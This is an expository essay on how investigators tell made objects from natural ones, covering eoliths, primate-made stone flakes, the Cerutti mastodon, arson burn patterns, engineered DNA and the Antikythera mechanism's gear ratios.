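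Boudry and Leuridan think that we can test the claim that living things were designed, and that it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't unify it. A theory unifies facts when it gives one explanation for many things that would otherwise each need their own. For example, a human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain much the same bones in much the same arrangement. Biologists explain this by descent from a common ancestor, which also explains a great many other similarities between species. A designer might have wanted the bones to match too, but someone who says so will often have to suppose a separate wish for each further similarity.

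They also think Sober is wrong to dismiss the argument from imperfections. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. The octopus eye has no such gap. Critics of design say a competent engineer would have done better, and Sober replies that we don't know what the designer was trying to achieve. This reply works for someone who makes no claims about the designer's goals. But an advocate who says the eye's lens shows that a designer wanted good vision has named a goal, and the blind spot is evidence against that hypothesis.

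In the warehouse, the design hypothesis unified the evidence. If someone built the machine for a person to operate, that explains why it had switches and dials and why both were on the outside. The inspectors could assume this without knowing the machine's purpose.

### Gears on an alien planet

The inspectors could also assume that the operator had hands and eyes. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, imagined a case where even this is uncertain, in which he lands on an alien planet and finds a machine of gleaming metal. Large currents flow through its flexible cables, which superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) at high temperatures, and dozens of perfectly meshed gears turn together. He would not know what the machine was doing, but he would recognise it as the product of an alien intelligence.

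This puzzled Yudkowsky because he thinks of intelligence as the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If we don't know what the target is, it's hard to see how we can tell whether anyone has hit it. For all we know, a cloud or a clump of dirt would have served the aliens' purpose just as well.

His solution is that we can recognise answers to smaller problems that many goals have in common. Gears carry force from one place to another, which is useful whatever the force is for, because it is often more efficient to generate power in one place and distribute it. Metal keeps its shape, which helps anyone whose aims stay the same for long enough to need a lasting tool. Carrying force and keeping a shape are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else, so an alien who wants cheesecakes and one who wants paperclips may both need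 gears.

Uncertainty about the aliens' final goals therefore does little to weaken the case that the object is an artefact, just as it didn't matter whether the German machine was for testing radios or aiming guns. Even a 50% chance that the maker has no lasting goals and never makes gears would only halve the likelihood, as with the carvers who might have had no use for combs.

We also don't need to know beforehand what the gears should look like. Two gears mesh properly only if their teeth have the same spacing. If the spacing can take any of 100 values, and each of 12 wheels gets its value independently, the chance that all 12 match is 1 in 10²². We don't need to know which spacing the makers wanted, because we can compare the wheels with one another. (The calculation is wrong if the wheels have a common cause that gives them all the same spacing, as happens with the atoms in a crystal.)

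Yudkowsky assumes only that aliens' goals have some order and don't change at random from one moment or place to the next. He doesn't claim that all aliens want the same things, or that every possible agent has a use for gears. We also assume that goals have some order when we learn what someone wants. If we saw aliens making cheesecakes over and over, in many different places, we would conclude that they liked cheesecake.

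If we expected no order in an alien's goals, we would have to treat every arrangement of matter as equally likely to be its work, so gears would be no better evidence of a maker than dust on a desk. An agent whose goals really were that disordered would drop each task before finishing it, so we would find no sign of it even if we searched its planet thoroughly.

### Evolved gears and well-made bombs

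Natural selection also produces gears and high voltages, so neither proves that an intelligent agent made an object. Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton reported in 2013 that young planthoppers of the genus *Issus* have rows of teeth at the tops of their hind legs. The teeth mesh when the insect jumps, so that both legs push off together. Electric eels can generate several hundred volts.

Gears are therefore evidence of optimisation, meaning any process that favours arrangements that do some job well, including both natural selection and deliberate design. To infer intelligence from them, the visitor also has to consider how natural selection works. It requires things that reproduce and pass on their differences. A planthopper has parents and may have offspring, but a steel gearbox has neither, so it can't have evolved in the way that the insect did.

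The gearbox might still be the work of an animal that had no plan. Spiders build webs that solve a difficult engineering problem, and natural selection explains why they do it. On Earth, only humans make superconducting cables, so the cables are better evidence of intelligence than the gears. But a visitor to another planet wouldn't know what its animals could make.

This is close to Paley's argument about the watch. Yudkowsky replied that Paley was right that living things are highly optimised, but wrong to conclude that God was responsible. Alien engineers are also a different hypothesis from God, because we already know that the universe can produce intelligent beings. This is a fair point about the priors, but we still need to compare design with natural selection.

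It's harder to tell whether the alien machine is well made than whether someone made it. If we admire the gears because they hold together, we have assumed that they are meant to hold together. A well-made bomb is meant to fly apart. If the alien machine shook itself to pieces, it might be a badly made clock or a well-made weapon. In either case, the fact that its gears had meshed would still be evidence that someone made it.

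We could also be wrong to think that the object has a purpose, like an alien who takes a rubbish heap for a machine.

### Regular shapes and unreadable purposes

People who need to find artefacts quickly often look for simple signs of them. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram writes in *Recognizing artifacts*, a note in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that people usually find buildings in aerial photographs or wrecks in sonar images of the ocean floor by looking for straight edges.

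Regular shapes can be misleading, though. Wolfram says that it can take specific knowledge to tell that nobody cut a regular crystal, or that the wind made a pattern in sand. People have mistaken lenticular clouds, which are smooth and shaped like lenses, for UFOs. Salt usually forms cubes, but it can grow into grains with 12 faces if the water contains enough glycine, a simple amino acid. Someone who doesn't know this might think that a person had carved the grain.

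Complexity isn't a reliable sign of a mind either. The Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* describes a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a planet and sends a probe into them. The patterns change slightly, the spacecraft sends another probe in response, and a kind of conversation develops. Back on Earth, the spacecraft has another conversation by exchanging automated signals with a mobile phone mast. We would say there is intelligence behind the mast but only physics behind the swirls.

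Wolfram thinks there is no fundamental difference. According to his principle of computational equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. He is therefore willing to call the weather an alien intelligence, though he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to it. The Wolfram Institute essay describes technology as taking what exists in the world and applying it to human purposes. On this view, a storm counts as technology if we can find a use for it, such as charging a battery.

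The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, it doesn't undermine the inference from the gears. A storm may perform computations as sophisticated as an engineer's, but we still don't expect it to make 12 wheels with matching teeth. Wolfram's doubts matter more for makers whose work doesn't resemble ours. We recognise gears and cables because we have had to transmit force and electricity ourselves. If aliens did these jobs with something that looked like swirling gas, we would probably mistake it for weather.

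Even human artefacts can be hard to recognise. Wolfram mentions several long-running disputes about whether particular arrangements of soil or rocks are artefacts. Investigators usually compare the arrangements with known artefacts and check whether they line up with features of the landscape in a way that might indicate a purpose.

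## Telling made objects from natural ones in archaeology and forensics

Archaeologists, fire investigators and biologists have to decide whether somebody made or did something on purpose. They usually know a lot about the possible makers, who are human or closely related to humans, and they can experiment on the other processes that could have produced the same result. They have still made serious mistakes, often because they knew what people do but had never checked what happens when people aren't involved.

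### Eoliths and the angles of flake scars

In the late nineteenth century, collectors in England and France found chipped flints in gravels far older than any accepted trace of humans. They thought the flints were the first tools and called them eoliths, from the Greek for "dawn stones". Benjamin Harrison, a grocer in the Kent village of Ightham, collected many of them. Some looked like scrapers or borers, with a row of small chips along one edge.

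The collectors had chosen these stones from beds full of broken flint. If one naturally broken flint in 10,000 looks like a scraper, a bed of ten million will contain about a thousand lookalikes. Someone who sees only the stones a collector kept will take the resemblance as much stronger evidence of human work than it is.

Sceptics looked for broken flints that nobody could have meant as tools. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described a cement works near Mantes where machines churned flint-bearing chalk in water, knocking the flints together until they looked like eoliths. Five years later the archaeologist Henri Breuil reported similar stones from beds more than 50 million years old, where some of the flakes still lay beside the stones they had come from. Pressure in the ground must have detached them, because no toolmakers existed then.

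These finds showed that nature could make eoliths, but not how to tell whether people had made a particular collection. Alfred Barnes proposed a test in *The Differences between Natural and Human Flaking on Prehistoric Flint Implements* (1939). He measured the angle between the platform, the surface that received the blow or pressure, and the scar left by the flake. People making flakes usually strike near an edge with an angle of less than 90°, where flakes come off more easily, while shifting gravel presses on whatever edge is in the way. Barnes's rule was that a collection may count as human work if no more than 25% of these angles are 90° or more.

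Suppose a gravel pit yields chipped flints with 20 measurable scars, and these are their angles:

62°, 65°, 68°, 70°, 71°, 73°, 74°, 76°, 78°, 79°, 81°, 82°, 84°, 85°, 87°, 88°, 92°, 95°, 101°, 110°

Four of the 20 (20%) are 90° or more, so the collection passes. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose, using invented rates, that 10% of scars made by people have such angles, compared with 50% of natural scars. The probability of exactly four in 20 is then about 9% if people made the flints and 0.46% if natural processes did, a likelihood ratio of about 19 in favour of human manufacture.

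| Scars of 90° or more, out of 20 | Barnes's verdict | Likelihood ratio on the invented rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human | 19 to 1 for people |
| 5 | Human | 2 to 1 for people |
| 6 | Natural | 4 to 1 for nature |
| 8 | Natural | About 340 to 1 for nature |

At these rates, the evidence switches from favouring one origin to favouring the other close to Barnes's limit, but a collection that only just passes is hardly better evidence of human work than one that only just fails. The calculation also treats every scar as independent, so the ratios would be too extreme if one stone supplied half of the scars.

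The test is for collections, so it doesn't help much with one or two stones. *Comparative methods for distinguishing flakes from geofacts* (2014) deals with this problem at the Wenas Creek mammoth site in Washington State, where excavators had only two possible artefacts. The researchers applied three separate tests, first comparing the two stones with the features expected of made and natural flakes, based on published work.

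Barnes's test can also reject real tools. People who split small pebbles by smashing them on an anvil can leave many steep angles, so their work may look natural. The 25% limit depends on which human techniques and natural processes produced the samples, and Barnes didn't consider stones broken by monkeys.

### Flakes that monkeys make by accident

Wild bearded capuchins in Brazil's Serra da Capivara National Park hammer stones against cobbles in a cliff face. Tomos Proffitt and colleagues studied the broken stones in *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (2016). According to the University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are ‘not unique’* (2016), they examined 111 of these stones, including some they picked up just after a monkey dropped them. About half of the flakes had conchoidal (scoop-shaped) fractures, which archaeologists associate with deliberate toolmaking.

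The monkeys never used the flakes to cut or scrape. They often licked the stone they had been hitting, and the researchers suggest the monkeys may want powdered quartz or lichen. The monkeys are agents and break the stones on purpose, but the sharp flakes are an unintended by-product.

In Thailand, long-tailed macaques make stone flakes by accident when they crack oil-palm nuts. They put a nut on a stone anvil and hit it with another stone, and sometimes the two stones collide. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,119 pieces collected from 40 places where the monkeys cracked nuts, including 133 complete flakes, 86 broken ones and 27 stones from which flakes had come off. The researchers recorded size, shape, platform angle, the number and direction of earlier scars, and how much of the stone's natural surface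 remained.

They compared the macaque flakes with flakes from 17 sites between about 3.3 and 1.5 million years old. Most of these belong to the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple stone tools in Africa. Individual macaque flakes fell within the range of the ancient ones, but as a group they were smaller and thicker than the flakes at most sites, and had less cutting edge for their mass than those at any site.

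The team also tested how many macaque flakes could go undetected in an ancient collection. They drew a random sample of flakes from each Oldowan site, replaced some with macaque flakes, and used a statistical test to look for a difference. They then repeated the test with increasing shares of macaque flakes. According to the results section, macaque flakes could replace between 30% and 70% of an Oldowan collection before the difference became significant, but the discussion gives a range of about 20% to 30%. Even the lower range is large, but a test can miss a difference when samples are small, and the team limited each sample to the size of the smallest collection. The percentages therefore aren't a reliable measure of how alike the flakes are.

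Proffitt and colleagues concluded that archaeologists would probably think the macaque stones were made deliberately if they found them at an ancient site. This resemblance doesn't mean that monkeys or accidents produced the early tools, and Proffitt says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Stone Flakes Made by Monkeys Raise Questions About Early Human Tools* that he wouldn't go so far as to call all the old material unintentional.

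A follow-up shows why whole collections are more informative than single flakes. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) examined 357 pieces left by yellow-breasted capuchins, another Brazilian species that cracks nuts with stones, and compared these and the macaque stones with ancient collections. The monkeys' flakes varied more in size, had steeper platform angles, and more often came from an unprepared surface. Most of the stones that the monkeys' flakes came from had been flaked on only one face, while Oldowan toolmakers more often turned the stone and struck several faces.

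The macaque flakes had an average platform angle of 81.3°, with a standard deviation of 18.7°. If the angles follow a bell curve, about 32% are 90° or more. The capuchin flakes averaged 89°, so nearly half of them probably are. Both collections might fail Barnes's test. The comparison is rough because Barnes measured the scar left on the stone and the primate researchers measured the flake. The 2023 study also found no consistent difference in angle when it compared the macaque flakes with those from each ancient site separately.

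The follow-up shows how researchers could misidentify stones by relying on measurements alone. In a statistical comparison of technological features, the capuchin stones fell within the range of the early Acheulean, a later tradition known for large cutting tools that took more skill to make. The researchers say the monkeys' stones clearly don't belong to that tradition. They know this because they found the stones beside fresh nutshells and had filmed monkeys cracking nuts in the area.

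Archaeologists also rely on context. In *Scientific American*'s "Wild Monkeys' Stone 'Tools' Force a Rethink of Human Uniqueness", the archaeologist Hélène Roche argues that the capuchin flakes should not cast doubt on who made the early African tools. Archaeologists have studied hundreds of these collections, and many were found with fossils of human ancestors or cut-marked bones. A nut-cracker may be almost as likely as a toolmaker to produce a sharp flake, but cut marks on a bone are much more likely if someone wanted a sharp edge. The cut marks also provide the kind of independent evidence of a maker's goals that Sober asks for.

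The same article describes a harder case at Pedra Furada, a group of sites near the capuchins' home. Some archaeologists think broken stones found there show that people were in Brazil more than 20,000 years ago. James Adovasio thinks the stones broke when they fell from a cliff, and jokes that they aren't up to capuchin standards. Eric Boëda, who leads the excavations, replies that they are more complex than anything the monkeys make and that some have traces of use on meat and plants. If he is right about the traces of meat, they are evidence against both explanations, because a fall wouldn't leave them and capuchins don't butcher animals.

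### The Cerutti mastodon

In 1992 a road crew in San Diego uncovered several large cobbles and the bones of a mastodon, an extinct relative of the elephant. Steven Holen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2017 that somebody had used the cobbles to smash the bones. Their evidence was the damage to the bones and stones and how close together these lay, according to Scientific American's *Ancient Bones Spark Fresh Debate over First Humans in the Americas* (2017). They thought whoever broke the bones wanted marrow or raw material for bone tools.

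None of this would be surprising at a younger site, but uranium dating put the bones at about 130,000 years old, give or take 9,000. That is more than 100,000 years older than the oldest commonly accepted sites in the Americas, so the prior probability that people were there was very low. Suppose it was one in 10,000, and the damage was 100 times as likely if people had caused it. The probability that they did would still be only about 1%.

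Critics proposed several other causes of the damage. Gary Haynes suggested that earthmoving during the road works might have caused it, and in *Reply to Holen et al. Regarding the Cerutti Mastodon* (2018) he complained that nobody had yet considered this adequately. Holen's team pointed to mineral crusts on some of the broken surfaces. If the crusts formed where the bones lay, those breaks happened long before the road works. This is a good reply about those breaks, but it doesn't show that people caused them.

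Ferraro and colleagues (2018), in *Contesting early archaeology in California*, argue that common geological processes explain the site better. Holen and colleagues (2018), in *Holen et al. reply*, say that this explanation requires an alluvial fan, a spread of sediment left by flowing water, to bring the cobbles to the site. Flowing water must then have removed the fan while leaving the cobbles and matching fragments of stone and bone in place. They say there is no geological evidence that the fan existed. If they are right, Ferraro and colleagues have added an assumption only because their explanation needs it, which Sober forbids advocates of design to do.

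Holen's team had also broken elephant bones with stones and found similar damage. Magnani and colleagues criticised this use of experiments in the journal *Antiquity* in 2019. Such an experiment can show that people with hammerstones could have caused the damage, but not how often other processes cause it. Barnes and the primate researchers had both studied flakes that nobody made on purpose. The equivalent experiment for Cerutti would be to bury large bones among cobbles and then crush them with sediment, trampling animals or heavy machinery.

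Eren and Bebber (2019), in *The Cerutti Mastodon site and experimental archaeology's quiet coming of age*, found the criticisms convincing. They said that archaeologists have no reason to include the site in their accounts of how people reached the Americas until its advocates do much more work and others replicate it. In 2020, Luc Bordes and colleagues, including two of the original authors, reported microscopic bone residues on cobbles from the site. The residues support the claim that the cobbles struck bone, but they are weaker evidence that a person was holding the cobbles, since one pressed against a bone in the ground might also pick up residue.

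The most useful evidence may come from other sites. *The Cerutti Mastodon Site* (2017), a comment in *PaleoAmerica*, called for a concerted search for other very old sites in North and South America. People who could reach California would probably have left traces in more than one place. If archaeologists find unmistakable tools of the same age, the prior probability that people were there so early will rise, and the cobbles will look much more convincing as tools. Each thorough search that finds nothing makes the claim a little less likely.

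### Burn patterns and arson

Fire investigators used to learn from older colleagues that certain marks were signs of arson, but for a long time hardly anyone had checked whether accidental fires left the same marks. Investigators took puddle-shaped burns on a floor as a sign that someone had poured petrol there, and a web of fine cracks in window glass as a sign that the fire had been unusually hot and fast. They also found heavy charring near the floor suspicious, because fire normally burns upwards.

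An ordinary fire can char a floor without any petrol. Hot gas and smoke collect under the ceiling and radiate heat downwards. When the gas reaches roughly 600°C, almost everything in the room that can burn ignites within seconds, including the carpet. This is called flashover. The fire then burns most fiercely where it gets air, so the floor near a door may char more deeply than the place where the fire began.

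John Lentini, a fire investigator, helped to show that a house fire started without a flammable liquid can leave floor burns that look like evidence of one. *The Lime Street Fire* (1992) describes the case, a 1990 fire in Jacksonville, Florida, that killed six people. Prosecutors charged Gerald Lewis with murder and accused him of starting the fire with a flammable liquid, but Lewis said it had started on a sofa. Lentini and fellow investigator John DeHaan furnished a similar house nearby in the same way and set light to the sofa without using any liquid. The room reached flashover in about four and a half minutes, and the fire left floor burns like those in Lewis's house. The prosecutors dropped the charges.

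The cracked glass turned out to be misleading too. After a brush fire destroyed thousands of homes in the hills around Oakland, California, in 1991, Lentini and two colleagues examined 50 of the burnt houses and found cracked glass in about a quarter of them, though nobody had poured petrol there. Lentini then tested glass in a laboratory and found that it cracked when he sprayed water on it while it was hot, as firefighters do, but not when he heated it rapidly.

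A single test burn shows that an accident can leave a given pattern, but measuring how often investigators misread patterns requires testing them on fires whose cause is known. Steven Carman, then an investigator with the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, reported such a test in *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* (2008). In Las Vegas in 2005, he and his colleagues burned two furnished rooms, letting each fire continue for about two minutes after flashover. They then asked 53 investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Only three were right about the first room and three about the second.

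If the investigators had guessed at random, about 13 of the 53 would have been right each time. They did worse because they followed the rule of looking for the heaviest burning, which led them to the wrong place, where the fire had the most air.

Instructors ran a similar exercise in Oklahoma City in 2007 and varied how long the rooms burned after flashover:

| Time burning after flashover | Investigators who chose the correct quarter |
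|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 84% |
| 70 seconds | 69% |
| 3 minutes | 25% |

After three minutes, the investigators did no better than chance. These figures measure mistakes about where a fire began, not about whether it was arson, but the first mistake often leads to the second. If an investigator looks in the wrong corner and finds no heater, socket or cigarette there, arson may seem the only explanation left. Two patches of heavy burning can also look like two separate fires, which accidents seldom cause.

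Nobody knows how often investigators have mistaken accidents for arson. The best-known disputed case is Cameron Todd Willingham's. His three daughters died in a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, in 1991. *Trial by Fire* (2009), David Grann's article in *The New Yorker*, reports that a deputy fire marshal found more than 20 signs of arson. A jury convicted Willingham of murder, and Texas executed him in 2004. In 2009 Craig Beyler, a fire scientist reviewing the case for the Texas Forensic Science Commission, concluded that there was no scientific basis for calling the fire arson.

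Twenty signs add no evidence of arson if flashover produces them just as often as arson does. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and twenty such ratios multiplied together still give 1. Even if each sign slightly favoured arson, multiplying the ratios as though the signs were independent would be wrong, because one flashover can produce many of them at once.

A puddle-shaped burn may be much better evidence of arson in a small fire than in a room that reached flashover. If poured petrol left such a burn in half of small fires, and accidents did so in one in 100, the burn would be 50 times as likely after arson as after an accident. So an investigator first has to work out whether the room reached flashover, and how long it burned afterwards.

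Chemical traces of petrol or lighter fluid are better evidence, because flashover doesn't produce them. But they can have an innocent source. In Willingham's case, the laboratory found that residue from near the front door was of the kind lighter fluid leaves, and Grann notes that the family had kept a charcoal grill on the porch.

### Traces of technique in engineered DNA

Genetic engineering often leaves traces in a microbe's DNA. Many engineers insert genes with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that cells can copy, and build their plasmids from a limited stock of standard parts. *DNA signatures for detecting genetic engineering in bacteria* (Allen, Gardner and Slezak, 2008) identified short sequences that occur in these artificial plasmids but not in the natural plasmids and microbial genomes then available for comparison. Someone who finds several of these sequences in a microbe has good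 reason to suspect that it was engineered, even without knowing what the change was for.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the genes moved between species naturally. Bacteria exchange genes all the time, and some insert them into plants. Plant engineers often use one of these, *Agrobacterium*, to insert genes into crops. *Agrobacterium* genes in a crop therefore don't prove that it came from a laboratory. Kyndt and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had found such genes in all 291 samples of cultivated sweet potato they tested. The genes had entered the plant naturally, long before genetic engineering existed.

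It is sometimes also possible to tell which laboratory made something, because laboratories have habits, such as reusing a favourite part or joining parts in a particular order, that a computer program can learn to recognise from examples. Nielsen and Voigt, in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (2018), trained one such program, a neural network, on plasmids from Addgene, a non-profit organisation that stores and distributes them. They then tested whether it could identify which of 2,230 laboratories had made plasmids that weren't in its training data. It was right 48% of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its top ten predictions 70% of the time. A random guess would be right about once in 2,230 attempts.

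Later methods did better. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley and colleagues (2020) reached 70% accuracy in choosing among more than 1,300 laboratories. Wang and colleagues (2021) reported 76% for PlasmidHawk, a program that looks for stretches of DNA a new plasmid shares with earlier ones. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different sets of laboratories and plasmids.

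Alley's team also checked whether the program's probabilities were accurate. If it gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. Its probabilities were within 1.6% of this ideal on average. An investigator can therefore combine them with other evidence, such as who had the right equipment, instead of treating the program's first choice as conclusive.

But these tests use plasmids from laboratories already in the database, and almost all of the plasmids came from people with no reason to hide. A program that has to choose from a fixed list of laboratories will name one even when the real maker isn't on the list. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could also copy another laboratory's habits or remove the usual traces. A change to a single letter of DNA may be impossible to tell from a natural mutation.

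It is difficult to tell whether a sample is engineered when engineered samples are rare. Suppose a test detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of natural ones. If one sample in 10,000 is engineered, a million samples will include 100 engineered ones, and the test will find 90 of them. It will also flag 9,999 natural samples, so fewer than 1% of the samples it flags will be engineered. The test is still useful for choosing which samples to examine more closely, but a flagged sample is a poor reason to accuse anyone.

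Makers sometimes label their work. When researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into a bacterium in 2010, they included four "watermarks", stretches of DNA that encoded names and quotations. No known natural process would produce these, and anyone who can decode them learns who the makers were.

### Keeping context apart from measurement

Context helped to identify the monkeys' stones, but it can mislead people who expect a particular answer. Dror, Charlton and Péron showed this in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged to be a match some years earlier. The examiners didn't know this and thought the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked a man to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three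 now said that the prints didn't match, one said there wasn't enough information to decide, and only one gave the same answer as before.

Five examiners are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the experiment shows that people can read the same marks differently after hearing a story about them. Fire investigators may be more likely to interpret burn marks on a floor as evidence of petrol if they know that the neighbours suspect the father.

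A court can count the same evidence twice if testimony it hears has also influenced how an investigator interprets the physical evidence. Suppose the neighbours' testimony is ten times as probable if the fire was arson as if it was an accident, while the burn pattern is equally probable either way. The correct combined ratio is ten. If the testimony leads the investigator to report that the pattern also favours arson by ten to one, the court will multiply the two ratios and get 100.

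To prevent this, someone who doesn't know the story can examine the marks and write down a judgement first. A colleague can then combine that judgement with the testimony. Archaeologists could do the same by mixing disputed stones with known tools and naturally broken stones, then asking specialists to sort them without saying where any came from. The specialists' mistakes on the known stones would show how far to trust their judgements on the disputed ones.

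## Deriving new predictions from a design hypothesis

Investigators who think someone made an object can test the idea by predicting something they haven't yet seen. They propose a purpose, add what they know about the maker's tools and limitations, work out what else should be true of the object, and check whether it is.

Suppose the walker takes the comb home and proposes that someone made it to untangle hair. The local carvers had only flint blades, so there should be fine parallel scratches at the bottom of each gap, where a blade went back and forth. Years of combing should also have polished the sides of the teeth. The walker couldn't see either on the beach, but can check for both with a microscope. The scratches would be further evidence that someone made the comb, and the polish would be evidence of what it was for.

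### Prediction and accommodation

The walker has predicted the polish, because it follows from the hypothesis and the walker didn't use it in forming the hypothesis. If the walker had noticed the polish first and proposed hair to explain it, that would have been accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to known facts. A predicted fact doesn't have to be new. The polish would still count as predicted if someone else had recorded it years ago, as long as the walker didn't rely on it.

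Philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters. Keynes thought it didn't, and Bayes's theorem seems to support him, since the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis doesn't depend on when anyone learned of the evidence. Yet most people would object to a scientist who claimed to have predicted data she had already gathered. *State of the field*, an article on why novel predictions matter, quotes the view that such a claim would be as dishonest as fabricating results.

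Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference by overfitting, which means fitting a hypothesis so closely to the data that it captures accidents as well as the process that produced the data. Suppose a piece of a broken ruler has gaps of 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 2.8 and 3.2 mm between its marks. The maker may have wanted gaps of 3 mm and made small slips, or may have wanted exactly these gaps, repeated along the whole ruler. Only the repeating pattern fits the piece perfectly. But if the maker wanted 3 mm, and the slips elsewhere are just as large but unrelated to these, using the repeating pattern to predict the gaps on a new piece will typically give errors about 40% larger than predicting 3 mm every time.

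Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. An investigator who assumes even spacing and estimates a single number from the marks is fairly safe from overfitting. It's harder to trust someone who shows us only a finished hypothesis, because we can't tell how many others they tried or how many exceptions they added. If they use it to predict a new fact correctly, overfitting becomes a less likely explanation of its earlier success.

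### Why the gears needed certain numbers of teeth

In 1901 sponge divers recovered a corroded lump of bronze from a shipwreck off Antikythera, an island between Crete and mainland Greece. It contained gears, dials and Greek inscriptions. The ship had sunk in the first century BC, and no known device from the next thousand years is as complex. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested that a user turned a crank to move pointers on the front and back.

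Nobody doubts that someone made the Antikythera mechanism. Researchers can also test claims about its purpose, because gears do arithmetic. When a gear with 64 teeth drives one with 38, the second turns 64/38 times for every turn of the first. One series of gears multiplies three such fractions:

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19

The first gear turns once a year, and the last turns 254 times in 19 years, which is how often the Moon goes round the zodiac in that time. Since 254 is twice 127, and 127 is prime, a maker who wanted this exact ratio needed a gear with 127 teeth or a multiple of 127.

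Price also suggested that the upper dial on the back showed 235 lunar months, which last almost exactly 19 years. In 2005 a team that included Tony Freeth took X-ray scans of the fragments. The scans revealed more than 2,000 hidden letters, and part of the text refers to a spiral with 235 divisions. Price had made his suggestion decades earlier, so he couldn't have fitted it to the inscription.

In Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer* (2009), Freeth describes estimating from the surviving part of the lower dial that the whole dial had between 220 and 225 divisions. He chose 223 because the Babylonians knew that similar eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, a period called the Saros cycle. Because 223 is prime, the dial needed a gear with 223 teeth. One researcher had counted 222 teeth on a large gear at the back, but Michael Wright, a curator at London's Science Museum, had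 revised this to 223.

The gear therefore supports Freeth's prediction even though Wright had counted its teeth first, because Freeth chose 223 without using that count. But this match alone is only moderately strong evidence, because if every number of teeth from 215 to 230 were equally likely, the gear would have 223 by chance one time in 16.

The symbols on the dial are better evidence. Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006), in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, identified 16 symbols, each a group of characters marking a month with a possible eclipse. The gaps between them were one, five or six months, as expected for eclipses. The team could try different starting dates until the pattern matched historical eclipses, so the match was partly accommodation. They then used the matching dates to predict where another 35 symbols had been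 on the dial, which can be checked if a missing piece is found.

### The gear with 53 teeth

Freeth revived an idea that Wright had rejected, that four small gears at the back of the Antikythera mechanism represent the Moon's changing speed. The Moon seems to move faster at some times than at others, and Greek astronomers had a theory of this, often attributed to Hipparchos. Wright had noticed that one of the gears has a pin that slides in a slot on its neighbour, and that the two have slightly different centres. This makes the second gear speed up and slow down. It also explains the purpose of the four gears, which had looked pointless because they all have 50 teeth, and equal gears don't normally change the rate of turning.

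The place in the zodiac where the Moon moves fastest also shifts, going all the way round in about nine years. To reproduce this, the large wheel carrying the small gears had to turn at the same slow rate. We can calculate the rate from the cycles on the dials. The Moon goes round the zodiac 254/19 times a year. A year has 235/19 lunar months, and every 223 lunar months contain 239 cycles of faster and slower motion. Subtracting the number of these cycles in a year from the number of trips round the zodiac gives:

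254/19 − (235 × 239)/(19 × 223) = 477/4,237, or about 0.11258 turns a year

Since 477 is 9 × 53, and 53 is prime, a maker who used these cycles needed a gear with 53 teeth. Wright had already estimated that one of the gears had 53. In the team's reconstruction, the gears that turn the large wheel produce exactly the right rate:

64/38 × 53/96 × 27/223 = 477/4,237

The team gave the lost gear 27 teeth, but they could have chosen any number. They might therefore have been able to make any tooth count on the surviving gear fit. The table shows how many teeth the lost gear would have needed if the surviving gear had a different number.

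| Teeth on the surviving gear | Teeth needed on the lost gear | Error with the nearest whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 28.06 | 0.2% |
| 52 | 27.52 | 1.7% |
| 53 | 27 | None |
| 54 | 26.5 | 1.9% |
| 55 | 26.02 | 0.07% |

Only a tooth count of 53 gives the exact rate, but gears with 55 and 26 teeth would have come so close that nobody using the mechanism could have noticed the difference. The number 53 is strong evidence, then, only if we assume that the maker calculated the rate from the two cycles. That assumption has good independent support, because both cycles appear on the dials. A circle is also awkward to divide into 53 equal parts, so a maker is unlikely to have done it without a reason. Freeth and colleagues call the count "powerful confirmation" of their account of the Moon's motion, which seems fair.

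### A correct prediction from a mistaken purpose

A small dial sits inside the upper dial on the back. Researchers thought it counted a 76-year period, which is four rounds of the 19-year cycle, so they expected it to have four sections. The 2005 scans confirmed that it has four.

They were wrong about its purpose, though. Freeth later read the word "NEMEA" beside one of the sections, and the historian Alexander Jones recognised it as a reference to the Nemean Games. The team then found the names of other athletic festivals, including the Olympics. These names showed that the dial tracked a four-year cycle of games, and that the mechanism wasn't purely an astronomical instrument. Both hypotheses predicted four sections, so finding them had given no reason to prefer the 76-year period.

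### The missing planets

In their 2006 reconstruction, Freeth and colleagues assumed five lost gears, including the one with 27 teeth, whose broken shaft is visible in the scans. Reconstructing the planetary gearing requires far more guesswork because almost all of it is missing, although inscriptions describe the planets and the main wheel has traces of bearings that could have carried their gears.

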